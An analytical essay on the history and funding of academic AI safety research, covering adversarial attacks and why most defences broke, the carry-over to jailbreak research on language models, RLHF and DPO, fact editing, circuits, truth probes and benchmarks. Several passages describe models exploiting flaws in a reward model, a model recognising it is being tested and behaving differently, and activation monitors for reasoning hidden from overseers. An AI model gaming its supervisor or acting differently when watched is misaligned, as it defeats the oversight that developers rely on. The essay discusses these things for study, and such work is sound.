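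A neural network has no such simple rule for the worst change, so the attacker has to search for it. At each step, a program calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss, then changes the pixel slightly in that direction. If a pixel's total change exceeds ε, the program reduces it to ε. To train a robust network, Mądry and colleagues ran this search on the training pictures and adjusted the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered versions, a method called adversarial training.

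The search is not guaranteed to find the worst change. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures and kept arriving at similar losses. They took this as evidence that other attacks of the same type would not do much better. They also found that a network had to be considerably larger to resist attacks than to classify unaltered pictures.

### Why academics and funders chose it

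A student could work with public photographs and a fairly small network, and report the result as a single percentage that reviewers understood. Attacks used the same mathematics as training. As Carlini put it, "If you can train your model, you can attack your model." He contrasted this with ordinary software, where people have to look for bugs one by one. He could tell within two days whether a new defence for image classifiers worked.

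Researchers also made it easy to compete. Mądry and colleagues published their code and invited others to attack their networks. Later, *RobustBench* (2020) ranked published defences on a public leaderboard. Few other problems on the safety lists had a shared benchmark open to anyone.

When Open Philanthropy funded Boneh and Tramèr, it explained that ML security tests how learned models perform in the worst case, and called this a promising way to ensure that they do the right thing in general. That reason holds even if nobody wants to make a model mistake a cat for guacamole. Carlini gave a similar reason for alignment researchers to think about attackers. If someone trying hard cannot make a model deceive its users, the model is unlikely to start doing so by chance.

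*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) makes a more specific argument. Many alignment methods use one model to help train or supervise another. In RLHF, for example, a reward model scores the main model's answers. If the reward model has flaws that the main model can exploit, the main model can get high scores without doing what people want. The essay rates this risk as high for RLHF and scalable oversight, and as low to medium for training a model to imitate people. These ratings are subjective, but the argument gives a reason to care about robustness even when there is no human attacker.

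The standard setting covers only part of this worry, because neither a model exploiting its supervisor nor a criminal has to keep changes below ε. Hendrycks and colleagues had this sort of problem in mind when they called for broader definitions of robustness in 2021. Resistance to small changes is best seen as a minimum requirement, since a supervisor that fails this test is unlikely to withstand less restricted attacks.

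### Papers and government money

The field grew quickly. A reading list by Carlini (2018), last updated in November 2019, linked to more than 1,000 papers on adversarial examples. His full list had 13,697 entries when he stopped updating it in September 2025, according to *New pages* by Waseda NSL, a research group at Waseda University in Japan that is continuing the list. The group had added another 2,806 entries by 1 September 2026. A classifier trained on Carlini's list selects these papers, many of which concern language models, robots or corrupted training data rather than small changes to pictures.

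Defences alone made up a large share of the work. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, wrote that the most recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences had each received between 50 and 100 submissions proposing a defence. Most of this work does not appear in the strict count of safety papers.

The US government also took up the problem. Route Fifty's *DARPA outlines adversarial AI defense* (January 2019) quoted the military research agency DARPA as calling the field "increasingly pessimistic" about finding defences that worked. DARPA responded with a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). The agency said in *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that it wanted defences against broad classes of attack, a theory to support them and a new way to test them. Researchers would begin with images and move on to video,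 audio and systems with several sensors.

GARD's participants included the University of Chicago, IBM and Google Research. Intel led another team with Georgia Tech and described its share as a four-year, multimillion-dollar effort. In December 2021, DARPA released a testbed, datasets and software for evaluating defences (DARPA, 2021). The materials listed on DARPA's *GARD* page include typical defences for researchers to practise on, and pictures for testing whether printed patches can fool an object-detection system.

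The programme was due to end in fiscal year 2024. The Pentagon requested $10 million for that year and nothing for 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). Some of the tools went to the Pentagon's central AI office. The military's reasons for funding robustness were far from Open Philanthropy's. A DARPA official gave the example of a sticker that makes a model mistake a tank for a school bus.

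That final-year request alone was nearly twice the roughly $5.4 million in Open Philanthropy's main group of robustness grants, so philanthropic money cannot have been the main cause of the field's growth. It may still have influenced what some researchers worked on and whom they met. For example, the speakers at the 2021 ICLR SecML workshop included Catherine Olsson of Open Philanthropy, three professors it had funded (Kolter, Wagner and Mądry) and its former fellow Aditi Raghunathan. Open Philanthropy later funded more of Raghunathan's research on adversarial examples at Carnegie Mellon.

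### Better scores, then a plateau

Most researchers tested defences on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues' best network labelled 46% of the pictures correctly under their strongest attacks. An ordinary network gets almost none right under such an attack. *RobustBench* has comparable figures for later models:

| Model | Accuracy, unaltered pictures | Accuracy under attack | Extra training pictures |
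|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | No |
| Hendrycks, ICML 2019 | 87.11% | 54.92% | Yes |
| Carmon, NeurIPS 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% | Yes |
| Gowal, October 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% | Yes |

Accuracy under attack rose by about 22 percentage points in under three years. Some of this came from training on more pictures and using larger networks rather than from new ideas about defence. The best model of October 2020 still mislabelled about a third of the pictures under attack, although people could label them easily.

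Carlini said these early results had made him fairly optimistic. If the trend had continued, accuracy would have been around 90% by the time of his talk, but progress had largely stalled after 2020. He said the field had produced more than 9,000 papers in ten years and made very limited progress on one small problem. He added that the problem might have been too hard, since the attacker has complete access to the model and controls every pixel.

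### Defences that did not work

Many other defences had seemed much better than adversarial training but failed when tested properly. According to Carlini's *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples* (2019), researchers had proposed defences in several hundred papers by August 2019, and others had quickly broken most of those defences.

The usual mistake was to make attacks harder to find but no less possible. One defence replaced a standard part of the network with a function that jumped abruptly whenever the picture changed slightly. Attacks that rely on a smooth path towards higher loss fail against these jumps, so the network appears robust, but a different search still finds the harmful changes. A weak attack does not reach the inner maximum in the formula, so the measured accuracy is higher than the true worst-case accuracy.

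Researchers knew about this mistake by 2018, when Carlini and two colleagues found it in most of the defences they examined from that year's ICLR. In response, Carlini and others, including the later grantees Mądry, Wieland Brendel and Dimitris Tsipras, wrote *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences. Other researchers could help improve the guide, which recommended adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence with full knowledge of how it works.

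This advice changed how researchers tested defences more than it improved the defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reported that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from near zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and almost all by 2020. They then examined 13 recent defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS and broke all of them with techniques that were already well known. Most of the defences gave no added protection. In all but one case, the defence's inventors replied and accepted that the attack worked.

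Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas rather than at random, but all had passed peer review at leading conferences. Carlini thought too few reviewers knew how to check a defence. The inventors also had little reason to look hard for flaws, because someone who spends six months on a defence and then breaks it has a negative result, which conferences rarely accept. He also thought reviewers rejected modest defences that worked against limited attackers, while accepting sweeping claims that were false.

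The problem continued after 2020. In his talk, Carlini tested a recent defence from a top security conference. It had 92% accuracy on unaltered pictures. Under the inventors' own attack, accuracy oddly rose to 100% on the pictures tested. Carlini changed one character in the code to reverse the direction of the search, and accuracy fell to 5%.

Robustness had a clearer metric than almost any other safety problem, but academics still published many wrong results. A funder who counted papers would have counted broken defences along with sound ones. Measuring robustness well took a fairly small group of specialists in attacks years of work, and conferences gave most authors little reason to do that work themselves.

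### Certified defences

Some researchers avoided the uncertainty about attacks by proving that none could succeed. In the four-pixel example, simple arithmetic proves that model B's score cannot fall below 0.2, so nobody needs to try different attacks. Neural networks are harder to analyse, but in 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published a method that works for large ones.

Their method adds random noise to a picture many times, runs the network on every noisy copy and takes the most common label. If nearly all the copies get the label "cat", a small change to the original can change only some of those labels. One can then calculate how much an attacker would have to change the picture before another label could become the most common. The method needs many runs of the network for each picture, and its guarantee holds only for changes up to that size.

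In his slides *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini (2022) said the result that surprised him most was certified robustness on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs. He jokingly compared six years of work on robust networks with a single diffusion model, which people had built to generate pictures, not to defend against attacks. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from pictures, so they can clean up noisy copies of an image before a classifier labels them.

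### What carried over to language models

In 2023, academics showed they could make safety-trained chat models misbehave. By then, many robustness researchers had begun to study language models, including several whom Open Philanthropy had supported. Florian Tramèr, who was a PhD student when Open Philanthropy funded him and Boneh, now works on the security of language models at ETH Zurich. He and Ludwig Schmidt co-wrote a paper with Carlini and others about whether aligned models stay aligned under attack. Hendrycks, the former fellow whose 2019 defence appears in the table above, led the 2021 problem list. Carlini moved from Google to Anthropic, and MATS's *Nicholas Carlini* lists deception and the control of untrusted models among the subjects on which he mentors new safety researchers.

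These researchers brought the habit of testing a defence against someone who knows how it works. That habit does not depend on pictures or on ε. But their best tool, the automated search for the worst change, works much less well on text, because a program cannot change a word slightly in the way it can make a pixel slightly brighter. Carlini told the alignment researchers that he did not think anyone knew how to evaluate a defence for a language model as reliably as one for an image classifier.

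A similarly pessimistic assessment came from Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. Carlini and Tramèr were the other two authors. They argued that the field had moved from a problem it could not solve to problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate, and warned that another decade of work might produce little. The main differences are these:

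| | Image classifiers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a failure | A wrong label | A harmful answer, which has no formal definition |
| Limit on the attacker | No pixel changes by more than ε | No agreed limit |
| Search for the worst case | Programs do better than people | People did better than programs |
| Cost of a defence | Lower accuracy on a fixed test | Less usefulness across any number of tasks |
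| Repeating a test | Researchers know exactly which model they are testing | Companies may change a model without saying so |

Researchers often ask a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, because people cannot read all the answers. Rando and colleagues pointed out that these judges make mistakes and can be attacked too. Some count any answer that is not a refusal as harmful, even if it contains nothing dangerous. A defence whose filter resembles the judge can also get a nearly perfect score, because the judge misses the same harmful answers as the filter. As with image classifiers, the first tests of several defences made them look stronger than they were.

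Certified defences have carried over least to language models. Their proofs start from a precise limit on the attacker and a precise definition of failure, and neither exists for language models. Rando and colleagues saw little hope of building defences on such principled foundations. Some researchers are still trying, and Waseda NSL lists a paper for August 2026 on certified robustness for multi-turn conversations.

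Language models may be easier to defend than image models because attackers have far fewer possible inputs to choose from. Carlini noted that an image can have a million numbers that vary continuously, whereas a prompt might have a thousand words, each from a fixed vocabulary. He was more worried that nobody would be able to tell whether a defence had worked.

Rando and colleagues also considered the reply that the old problem was easier to measure only because it was artificial. Researchers chose small pixel changes as a convenient first step, and few real attackers would limit themselves to those. The language-model failures that researchers are studying affect real users, so a rough answer about them may be more useful than an exact answer about altered photographs. This is a good reason to study the messier problems, and Rando and colleagues agreed that showing a clear and immediate danger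 can be valuable even without a precise definition of harm. For scientific progress, though, they recommended smaller problems with exact definitions, because a field that cannot solve those is unlikely to solve the larger ones.

Others reply that defences are already improving, since newer models are harder to attack than older ones and companies add safeguards around them. Rando and colleagues accepted that this might be true of typical attacks, but saw barely any improvement in the worst case. Whether typical or worst-case attacks matter more depends on the threat. Blocking most attempts at misuse prevents real harm, but a capable model searching for weaknesses in the model that supervises it may need to find only one.

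## Academic work that reached large language models

Robustness researchers mostly brought a way of working to language models. Other academic research, on learning from human feedback, interpretability and measurement, has led to training methods, findings and tests that people apply to the models directly. Companies took several of the decisive steps, and much of the money came from sources other than safety philanthropy.

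### Learning from human feedback

Bradley Knox and Peter Stone at the University of Texas at Austin published a method called TAMER in 2009, six years before the first call for proposals in AI safety. A person watches a program play a game such as Tetris and signals approval or disapproval. The program learns to predict these signals and picks the moves with the highest predicted approval. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, Leech listed TAMER among the academic ideas with value for alignment.

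Other academics asked people for comparisons instead of scores, since it is often easier to tell which of two attempts is better than to rate either one. Researchers in this area, called preference-based reinforcement learning, usually followed the same two steps as RLHF. They estimated a hidden score that would explain the comparisons, then trained the program to get a high score.

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, made learning from human comparisons work with neural networks. They used about 900 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to describe in a hand-written reward. In 2022 OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3. People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. ChatGPT followed later that year. University researchers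 had worked out much of the idea, but the companies had the large models and could pay people to judge the answers.

### Direct Preference Optimization

RLHF is awkward to run. After the reward model is trained on people's comparisons, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. During this stage the language model must keep generating new answers, several large networks must run together, and training is often unstable.

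In May 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*, by Rafailov, Sharma and four other Stanford researchers, showed that developers could skip the reward model and the reinforcement learning. The method starts from a 1952 formula by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry for the chance that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2. That chance is σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the answers and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability.

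For any reward r, mathematicians already knew the form of the best model under the penalty:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the starting model, β is the strength of the penalty and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Calculating Z(x) means summing over every possible answer y to the prompt x, which is far too expensive. But the formula can be turned round to give the reward:

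r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Two answers to the same prompt share the same Z(x), so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The chance that a person prefers one answer then depends only on probabilities that the two language models can calculate. This gives the loss for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO):

L(θ) = −E[ log σ( β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ) ]

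- **θ** is the list of parameters of the model in training, and **π_θ(y|x)** is the probability it gives to answer y after prompt x.
- **y_w** is the answer people preferred, and **y_l** is the one they rejected.
- **E** is the average over all the comparisons in the data.

In one comparison, with invented numbers and β = 0.5, the two models start out identical, so both ratios are 1. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the expression inside σ becomes 0.5 × (log 2 − log 0.5) = 0.69, and σ(0.69) is 67%.

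| | Preferred answer, new ÷ old probability | Rejected answer, new ÷ old probability | Predicted chance that people prefer it | Loss | Weight of the next correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Change in the right direction | 2 | 0.5 | 67% | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Change in the wrong direction | 0.5 | 2 | 33% | 1.10 | 0.67 |

The last column shows how strongly this pair affects the next adjustment. A pair that the model ranks wrongly counts twice as much here as one it ranks correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. A low β allows the model to move much further from the starting model. With β = 0.1, it would have to change the odds between the two answers by a factor of 1,024, instead of 4, to reach the same 67%.

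The experiments used models with up to 6 billion parameters, small enough for a university to handle. On one task, summarising Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for standard RLHF. In a smaller test, human judges favoured DPO over RLHF in 58% of judgments. When the researchers applied the same models to news articles without retraining, DPO's summaries won 36% of comparisons with human-written ones and RLHF's won 26%.

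The Stanford group depended on GPT-J and another model released by EleutherAI, comparisons that OpenAI had collected for summaries, and a set of 170,000 dialogues from Anthropic. It could improve a method that companies had already developed because some of them had shared their data.

Rafailov and colleagues thanked the US Office of Naval Research, two Stanford programmes that included a seed grant for AI in education, and several fellowships. They did not thank a safety funder, but two of the authors had received safety grants. Stefano Ermon won grants in both of the Future of Life Institute's rounds, and Chelsea Finn is on Good Ventures' list for the 2021 call, under "Other".

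Companies took up DPO quickly. Mistral, the French developer, used it to train the chat version of its Mixtral model and cited it in *Mixtral of Experts* (2024). In April 2025 Meta described a light round of DPO as the last stage in training Llama 4, after reinforcement learning. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their full training methods, so outsiders cannot tell how much they use DPO. Developers now also rely on rewards that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests, and reinforcement learning suits these better than DPO does.

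DPO removes the reward model but still relies on people's judgment. If people prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, training makes the model more likely to give the wrong one. DPO therefore does little to solve scalable oversight, one of the problems on the 2016 list. Some interpretability researchers hoped to avoid that problem by looking for the right answer inside the model.

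### Finding and changing a fact

A GPT-type model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each layer has attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. David Bau's group wanted to know which of these parts recall a fact, for example that the Space Needle is in Seattle.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, three times on each of 1,000 facts. In the first run, they recorded its internal activity on the normal sentence. In the second, they added random noise to the subject's name, so that the model often gave the wrong answer, such as the wrong city for the Space Needle. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one piece of the original activity to see whether the right answer came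 back.

The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activity only in layer 15 at the last token of the name recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward networks in the middle layers. Restoring the output of one of these networks recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention at the same token.

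If the facts really were there, it should be possible to change one. Meng and colleagues treated a matrix of parameters W in one of these networks as a lookup table. Multiplying W by a vector k that stands for the subject returns a vector v that holds information about it. To insert a new pair, k* and v*, their method (ROME) replaces W with

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

The vector Λ is proportional to v* − Wk*, the difference between the desired information and what the table returns now. The matrix C, calculated from the subjects and other text in a sample of Wikipedia, keeps changes to other entries small.

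They tested this on 7,500 false statements. A good edit should still hold when the prompt is reworded, and it should not affect similar subjects. For example, editing a model to say that the Space Needle is in Paris should not change where it says other Seattle buildings are.

| | New fact more likely than the true one | The same, after rewording | Similar subjects still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
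| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Ordinary further training | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

This is good evidence that the middle layers matter for recalling facts, because the edits also worked best at the places the first experiment had identified. It is weaker evidence that researchers can correct a model this way. ROME changes one fact at a time and only in one direction, so "The Space Needle is in Seattle" and "Seattle's landmark is the Space Needle" need separate edits. Human judges also found the edited model's writing somewhat less fluent than that of a model given a more cautious form of further training.

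Bau's group soon extended ROME to edit many facts at once, and others built further versions. But *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024), which tested ROME and three successors on small artificial models, found that an edit could distort what a model had learned about other subjects. Companies generally keep their models up to date by retraining them or letting them search the web.

Kevin Meng, Bau and Yonatan Belinkov acknowledged an alignment grant from Open Philanthropy. Bau and Belinkov both received awards under the 2021 call. The three first posted the paper in February 2022, two months before the awards, so they probably started the work without the grant, though it may have helped them finish and extend it. Meng and Bau also had funding from DARPA, including its explainable AI programme, and Belinkov had Israeli research funding.

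### A circuit for one kind of sentence

Other researchers tried to explain a single model behaviour from input to output. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small almost always gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John". In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced how the model does this through 26 of its 144 attention heads.

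Some of these heads detect that "John" appears twice. Others use that information to turn attention away from "John", and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. The researchers found each group by working backwards from the answer to the input. They replaced part of the model's activity with activity from a sentence about three unrelated people, and looked for the replacements that most weakened the preference for "Mary".

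To test the circuit, the researchers left the feed-forward networks alone and set every attention head outside the circuit to its average activity. The circuit kept 87% of the full model's preference for the right name. When the researchers switched off all the heads that copy the name, the preference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. A complete explanation should also predict the effect of damaging the circuit, so the researchers removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the results. They were close for random choices of heads, but differed by as much as 87% of the original preference when a program searched for the worst choice.

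The explanation led to a successful prediction. Because the circuit relies on repetition, Wang and colleagues expected that mentioning Mary a second time would disrupt it. When they tested this, the share of sentences in which the model rated "John" more likely than "Mary" rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. They admitted that somebody could have found such sentences without knowing about the circuit. GPT-2 small was also more than a thousand times smaller than GPT-3, and they had explained only how it handled one kind of sentence.

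Researchers still use the task to test interpretability methods. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because it has a single right word to check and an existing account to compare with.

All five authors worked at Redwood Research, a non-profit safety laboratory that Open Philanthropy funded. Jacob Steinhardt was also at Berkeley, and Buck Shlegeris had disagreed with Leech and argued that alignment needs focused attention. The authors did not thank a funder in the paper. Open Philanthropy's first list for the 2021 call includes a Kevin Wang, with no institution, among the interpretability recipients, but he may not be the Kevin Wang who co-wrote the paper.

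### What a model represents as true

Collin Burns, one of the 2021 Open Phil fellows, worked on a problem closer to deception. A model may give a false answer even though its internal activity contains the information needed for the right one. Researchers can train a small detector, called a probe, on statements that people have labeled true or false, but this fails where people do not know the answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues tried to train a probe without these labels.

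Their method takes a yes-no question, such as whether cats are mammals, and writes it out once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The probe reads the model's activity on each version and gives a probability that it is true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

averaged over the questions. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The other term is low when the probe is confident that at least one version is false. A probe that answers 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01. One that always answers 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, and one that calls both versions 90% likely has a loss of 1.45.

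Across five models and ten datasets, the probe was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after correcting for their tendency to favour one answer. A probe trained with the right answers reached 83.7%.

Another test placed a series of wrongly answered questions before each new one. One model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Burns and colleagues noted that correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model's answers, so its accuracy may have fallen because the prompt was unusual, not because it was giving answers that it internally represented as false. They did not test a model that was actively lying.

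More fundamentally, nothing in the loss identifies which side is "true", because a probe that answers 0.1 and 0.9 has the same loss as one that answers 0.9 and 0.1. The researchers reported accuracy for whichever labelling did better. Many things besides truth also change when "Yes" becomes "No". If a text says what a character named Alice thinks about each question, a probe that detects whether Alice would agree can be as consistent and confident as one that detects the truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), from Google DeepMind, proved this in general and showed in experiments that the method tends to find whatever difference is most prominent.

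*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) pursued the same aim with a different method. Researchers trained models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes trained on truthful examples could often still read the right answer from the models' internal activity. Open Philanthropy helped fund the work.

The paper by Burns and colleagues acknowledges Burns's fellowship, which came with a broad mandate instead of a set project. Steinhardt had a three-year grant from December 2019, and Dan Klein received funding through the 2021 call, under truthful and honest AI. Among these papers, this is the clearest case of safety money given to an academic before 2022 leading to work on a central alignment problem in language models.

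### What proved tractable at Anthropic

By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team had largely moved away from the kind of complete explanation that Wang and colleagues had attempted. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that a full account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. The team now prefers research that can help safety work within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Smith, Nanda and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Arthur Conmy, who helped find the 26-head circuit, was a co-author of that paper.

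Translating a model's internal activity into text has gone better. Anthropic trained Claude to describe its own activity in words people can read, and tools of this kind are the basis of monitors it runs on models in use. Lindsey's team does not consider these monitors reliable enough to be the main defence. It wants them because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so a developer who can read only the output may miss a problem that shows in the activity.

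Burns and colleagues were trying to do something close to this, though their method did not work as they had hoped. Simple probes have held up better. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts that researchers spent years mapping combinations of neurons to concepts, but that these maps generally did no better than simpler methods at practical tasks such as detecting lies.

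In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the leader of Google DeepMind's team gave an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised that it was being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test hard to interpret. Anthropic compared the model's activity on different sets of texts to find a pattern associated with this recognition, then weakened it and repeated the tests. The model behaved worse in some cases, a finding that did not require a complete circuit.

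Some researchers still pursue detailed explanations. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that about 90% of the neuron directions in Qwen3-32B, a Chinese open-weight model, have one main function. The essay *I Can See Everything* calls this an important result but disputes that it means interpretability is nearly solved. Knowing what most neurons respond to should make circuits easier to find, but researchers would still have to work out how the neurons combine.

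### MMLU, TruthfulQA and HELM

Tests are probably the main way academics have influenced how companies describe their models. The best-known example, usually called MMLU, came out in September 2020 from a group led by Dan Hendrycks at Berkeley that included Steinhardt and Burns, then a student at Columbia. The group's paper, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, collected 15,908 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine.

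MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%. The three smaller versions of GPT-3 scored about that, and the largest scored 43.9%. People recruited online scored 34.5%, and the researchers estimated that experts in each subject would score about 89.8%. Companies then reported MMLU scores for almost every important model. By 2025 the best models scored above the expert estimate, and the test could no longer distinguish between them.

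MMLU measures general ability. GPT-3 did badly on the benchmark's questions about morality and law, and the researchers found that the model's confidence could differ from its accuracy by 24 percentage points. But a model that knows more chemistry gets a higher overall score, even if it is no safer.

Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans designed the 817 questions in TruthfulQA (2021) to test whether language models repeat common misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and larger models tended to do worse. This seemed to be a safety problem that making models more capable would not fix.

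That changed as developers began training models on human feedback. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared models' results on safety tests with their general ability and found that around half of the tests, including those for truthfulness, mostly tracked ability. A high score on such a test may still reflect a real improvement, since a model that repeats fewer myths is better for its users, but it is poor evidence that a company has done any safety work beyond making the model more capable.

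Percy Liang's group at Stanford and many collaborators took a broader approach with HELM, published in November 2022. They ran 30 models through the same tasks and reported accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. Until then developers had chosen their own tests, which made their models hard to compare. *Safetywashing* found that bias and calibration were relatively weakly related to general ability, so parts of HELM measure more than general ability. Stanford later set up separate rankings called HELM Safety and HELM Capabilities, which suggests that one overall ranking would have mixed safety with capabilities.

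### Who paid

The table lists safety funding awarded before 2022, funding from the 2021 call, and other funding separately. A grant to an author may not have paid for the paper, so the table shows where the authors acknowledged the grant.

| Work | Safety funding before 2022 | The 2021 call | Other funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER, 2009 | None, as it came before the safety funders | None | University research |
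| Human feedback at companies, 2017 and 2022 | Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI may have helped | None | OpenAI and DeepMind |
| DPO, 2023 | Ermon had earlier grants, not acknowledged | Finn had a grant, not acknowledged | US Navy, Stanford, fellowships |
| Editing facts, 2022 | None acknowledged | Open Philanthropy grant, acknowledged | DARPA, Israeli funders |
| The 26-head circuit, 2022 | Open Philanthropy funded Redwood; Steinhardt had a grant | Possibly Wang | None acknowledged |
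| Finding what a model represents as true, 2022 | Burns's fellowship, acknowledged | Klein had a grant, not acknowledged | None acknowledged |
| MMLU, 2020 | Hendrycks had a fellowship and Steinhardt a grant | None | Several universities |
| TruthfulQA, 2021 | Evans had grants from the Future of Life Institute | None | Oxford and OpenAI |
| HELM, 2022 | Liang had a grant | None | Stanford |

Safety funders supported people involved in most of this work, but they contributed less to the work that companies used most. The large-scale version of learning from human feedback came from company laboratories, and a naval research grant helped pay for DPO. MMLU is the exception, because its lead author was an Open Phil fellow. Steinhardt is an author of three of the papers in the table, so counting papers makes the funders' reach look wider than counting people would.

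The 2021 call looks weak here partly because of its timing. Its awards came in April 2022, when some of these papers were already out or well advanced, and three of the nine lines of work began before the call opened. The table also omits the recipients' later publications on narrower subjects.

### Whether it mainly made models more capable

Critics object that some of the most successful safety research made AI more useful and so brought more powerful AI closer. Training with human feedback turned a program that continued text into an assistant that people would pay for. DPO made that kind of training cheaper for everyone, including developers who release their models without safeguards. MMLU gave companies a score to compete on. Some also worry that companies will use interpretability findings to build better models.

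Christiano answered the part about human feedback in 2023. He thought human feedback had probably made commercial chatbots arrive only a little sooner, since companies would soon have found other ways to make language models follow instructions. Researchers also needed a simple method that worked before they could study where it fails. Without models trained on human feedback, for example, nobody could have tested how such models learn to please their raters. A safety method that makes a model less useful may also never reach customers. Open Philanthropy had accepted this argument in its 2021 call, which asked for truthful models that still did well on standard tests.

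The reply makes a persuasive case that such research can have value, but a weaker case that philanthropists should fund it. If companies would soon have made their models follow instructions anyway, the research did little to speed them up, but a grant for it would also have added little. A funder who uses this assumption to dismiss the harm can't also claim credit for the benefits.

The objection also applies unevenly to the work in the table. It is strongest for human feedback and DPO, which change how a model behaves for every user, though safety funders paid for little of DPO. It has some force against MMLU, because developers can use a test to see which changes make their models more capable, even though the test doesn't train them. But MMLU also gave the public an early and fairly clear measure of how fast language models were improving, which was useful to people trying to forecast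 the risks. The objection applies least to Burns's probe and the 26-head circuit, which gave developers almost nothing they could sell.

*Safetywashing* offers a better way to choose which problems to fund. Some problems shrink as models become more capable, and companies have their own reasons to make more capable models. But in the same comparison, more capable models did worse on tests of sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, and on tests of knowledge that could help someone build weapons. A funder who wants to improve safety without mainly improving products has more reason to pay for work on problems like these.

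## Whether more money before 2022 would have changed much

The academic programmes up to and including the 2021 call cost about $67 million. If funders had given university groups another $50 million for safety research between 2016 and 2021, the total would have been about three-quarters higher. Nobody can know what effect this would have had, but a rough calculation shows which assumptions matter most.

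### A rough estimate

The calculation converts the money into students' time and then removes the time that would not have helped with language models:

useful student-years = (M ÷ c) × r × k

- **M** is the extra money, $50 million.
- **c** is the cost of one student for one year. Liang's grant works out at $111,000.
- **r** is the share of the time that really moves to safety problems from other subjects.
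- **k** is the share of that redirected time spent on subjects that carried over to language models.

Dividing $50 million by $111,000 gives about 450 student-years, enough for 90 students to do five-year PhDs.

The only evidence for r comes from Coefficient Giving's 2017 ratings of the 37 projects from the 2015 call. The staff thought four projects were likely to help the field grow, and the call probably made nine others possible. If all 13 count as redirected, r is 35% and 158 student-years remain. If only the four count, r is 11% and 49 remain. Both figures are proxies, because the staff rated the four for their effect on the field and did not say whether those researchers would have done the same work anyway.

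No source gives a value for k. The table assumes a fifth and shows how much the result changes with other values.

| Share that carried over (assumed) | Useful student-years if 13 of 37 projects were redirected | Useful student-years if 4 of 37 were |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 79 | 24 |
| A fifth | 32 | 10 |
| A twentieth | 8 | 2 |

If k is one-fifth, $50 million buys 10 to 32 student-years of relevant work, at $1.6 million to $5.1 million each.

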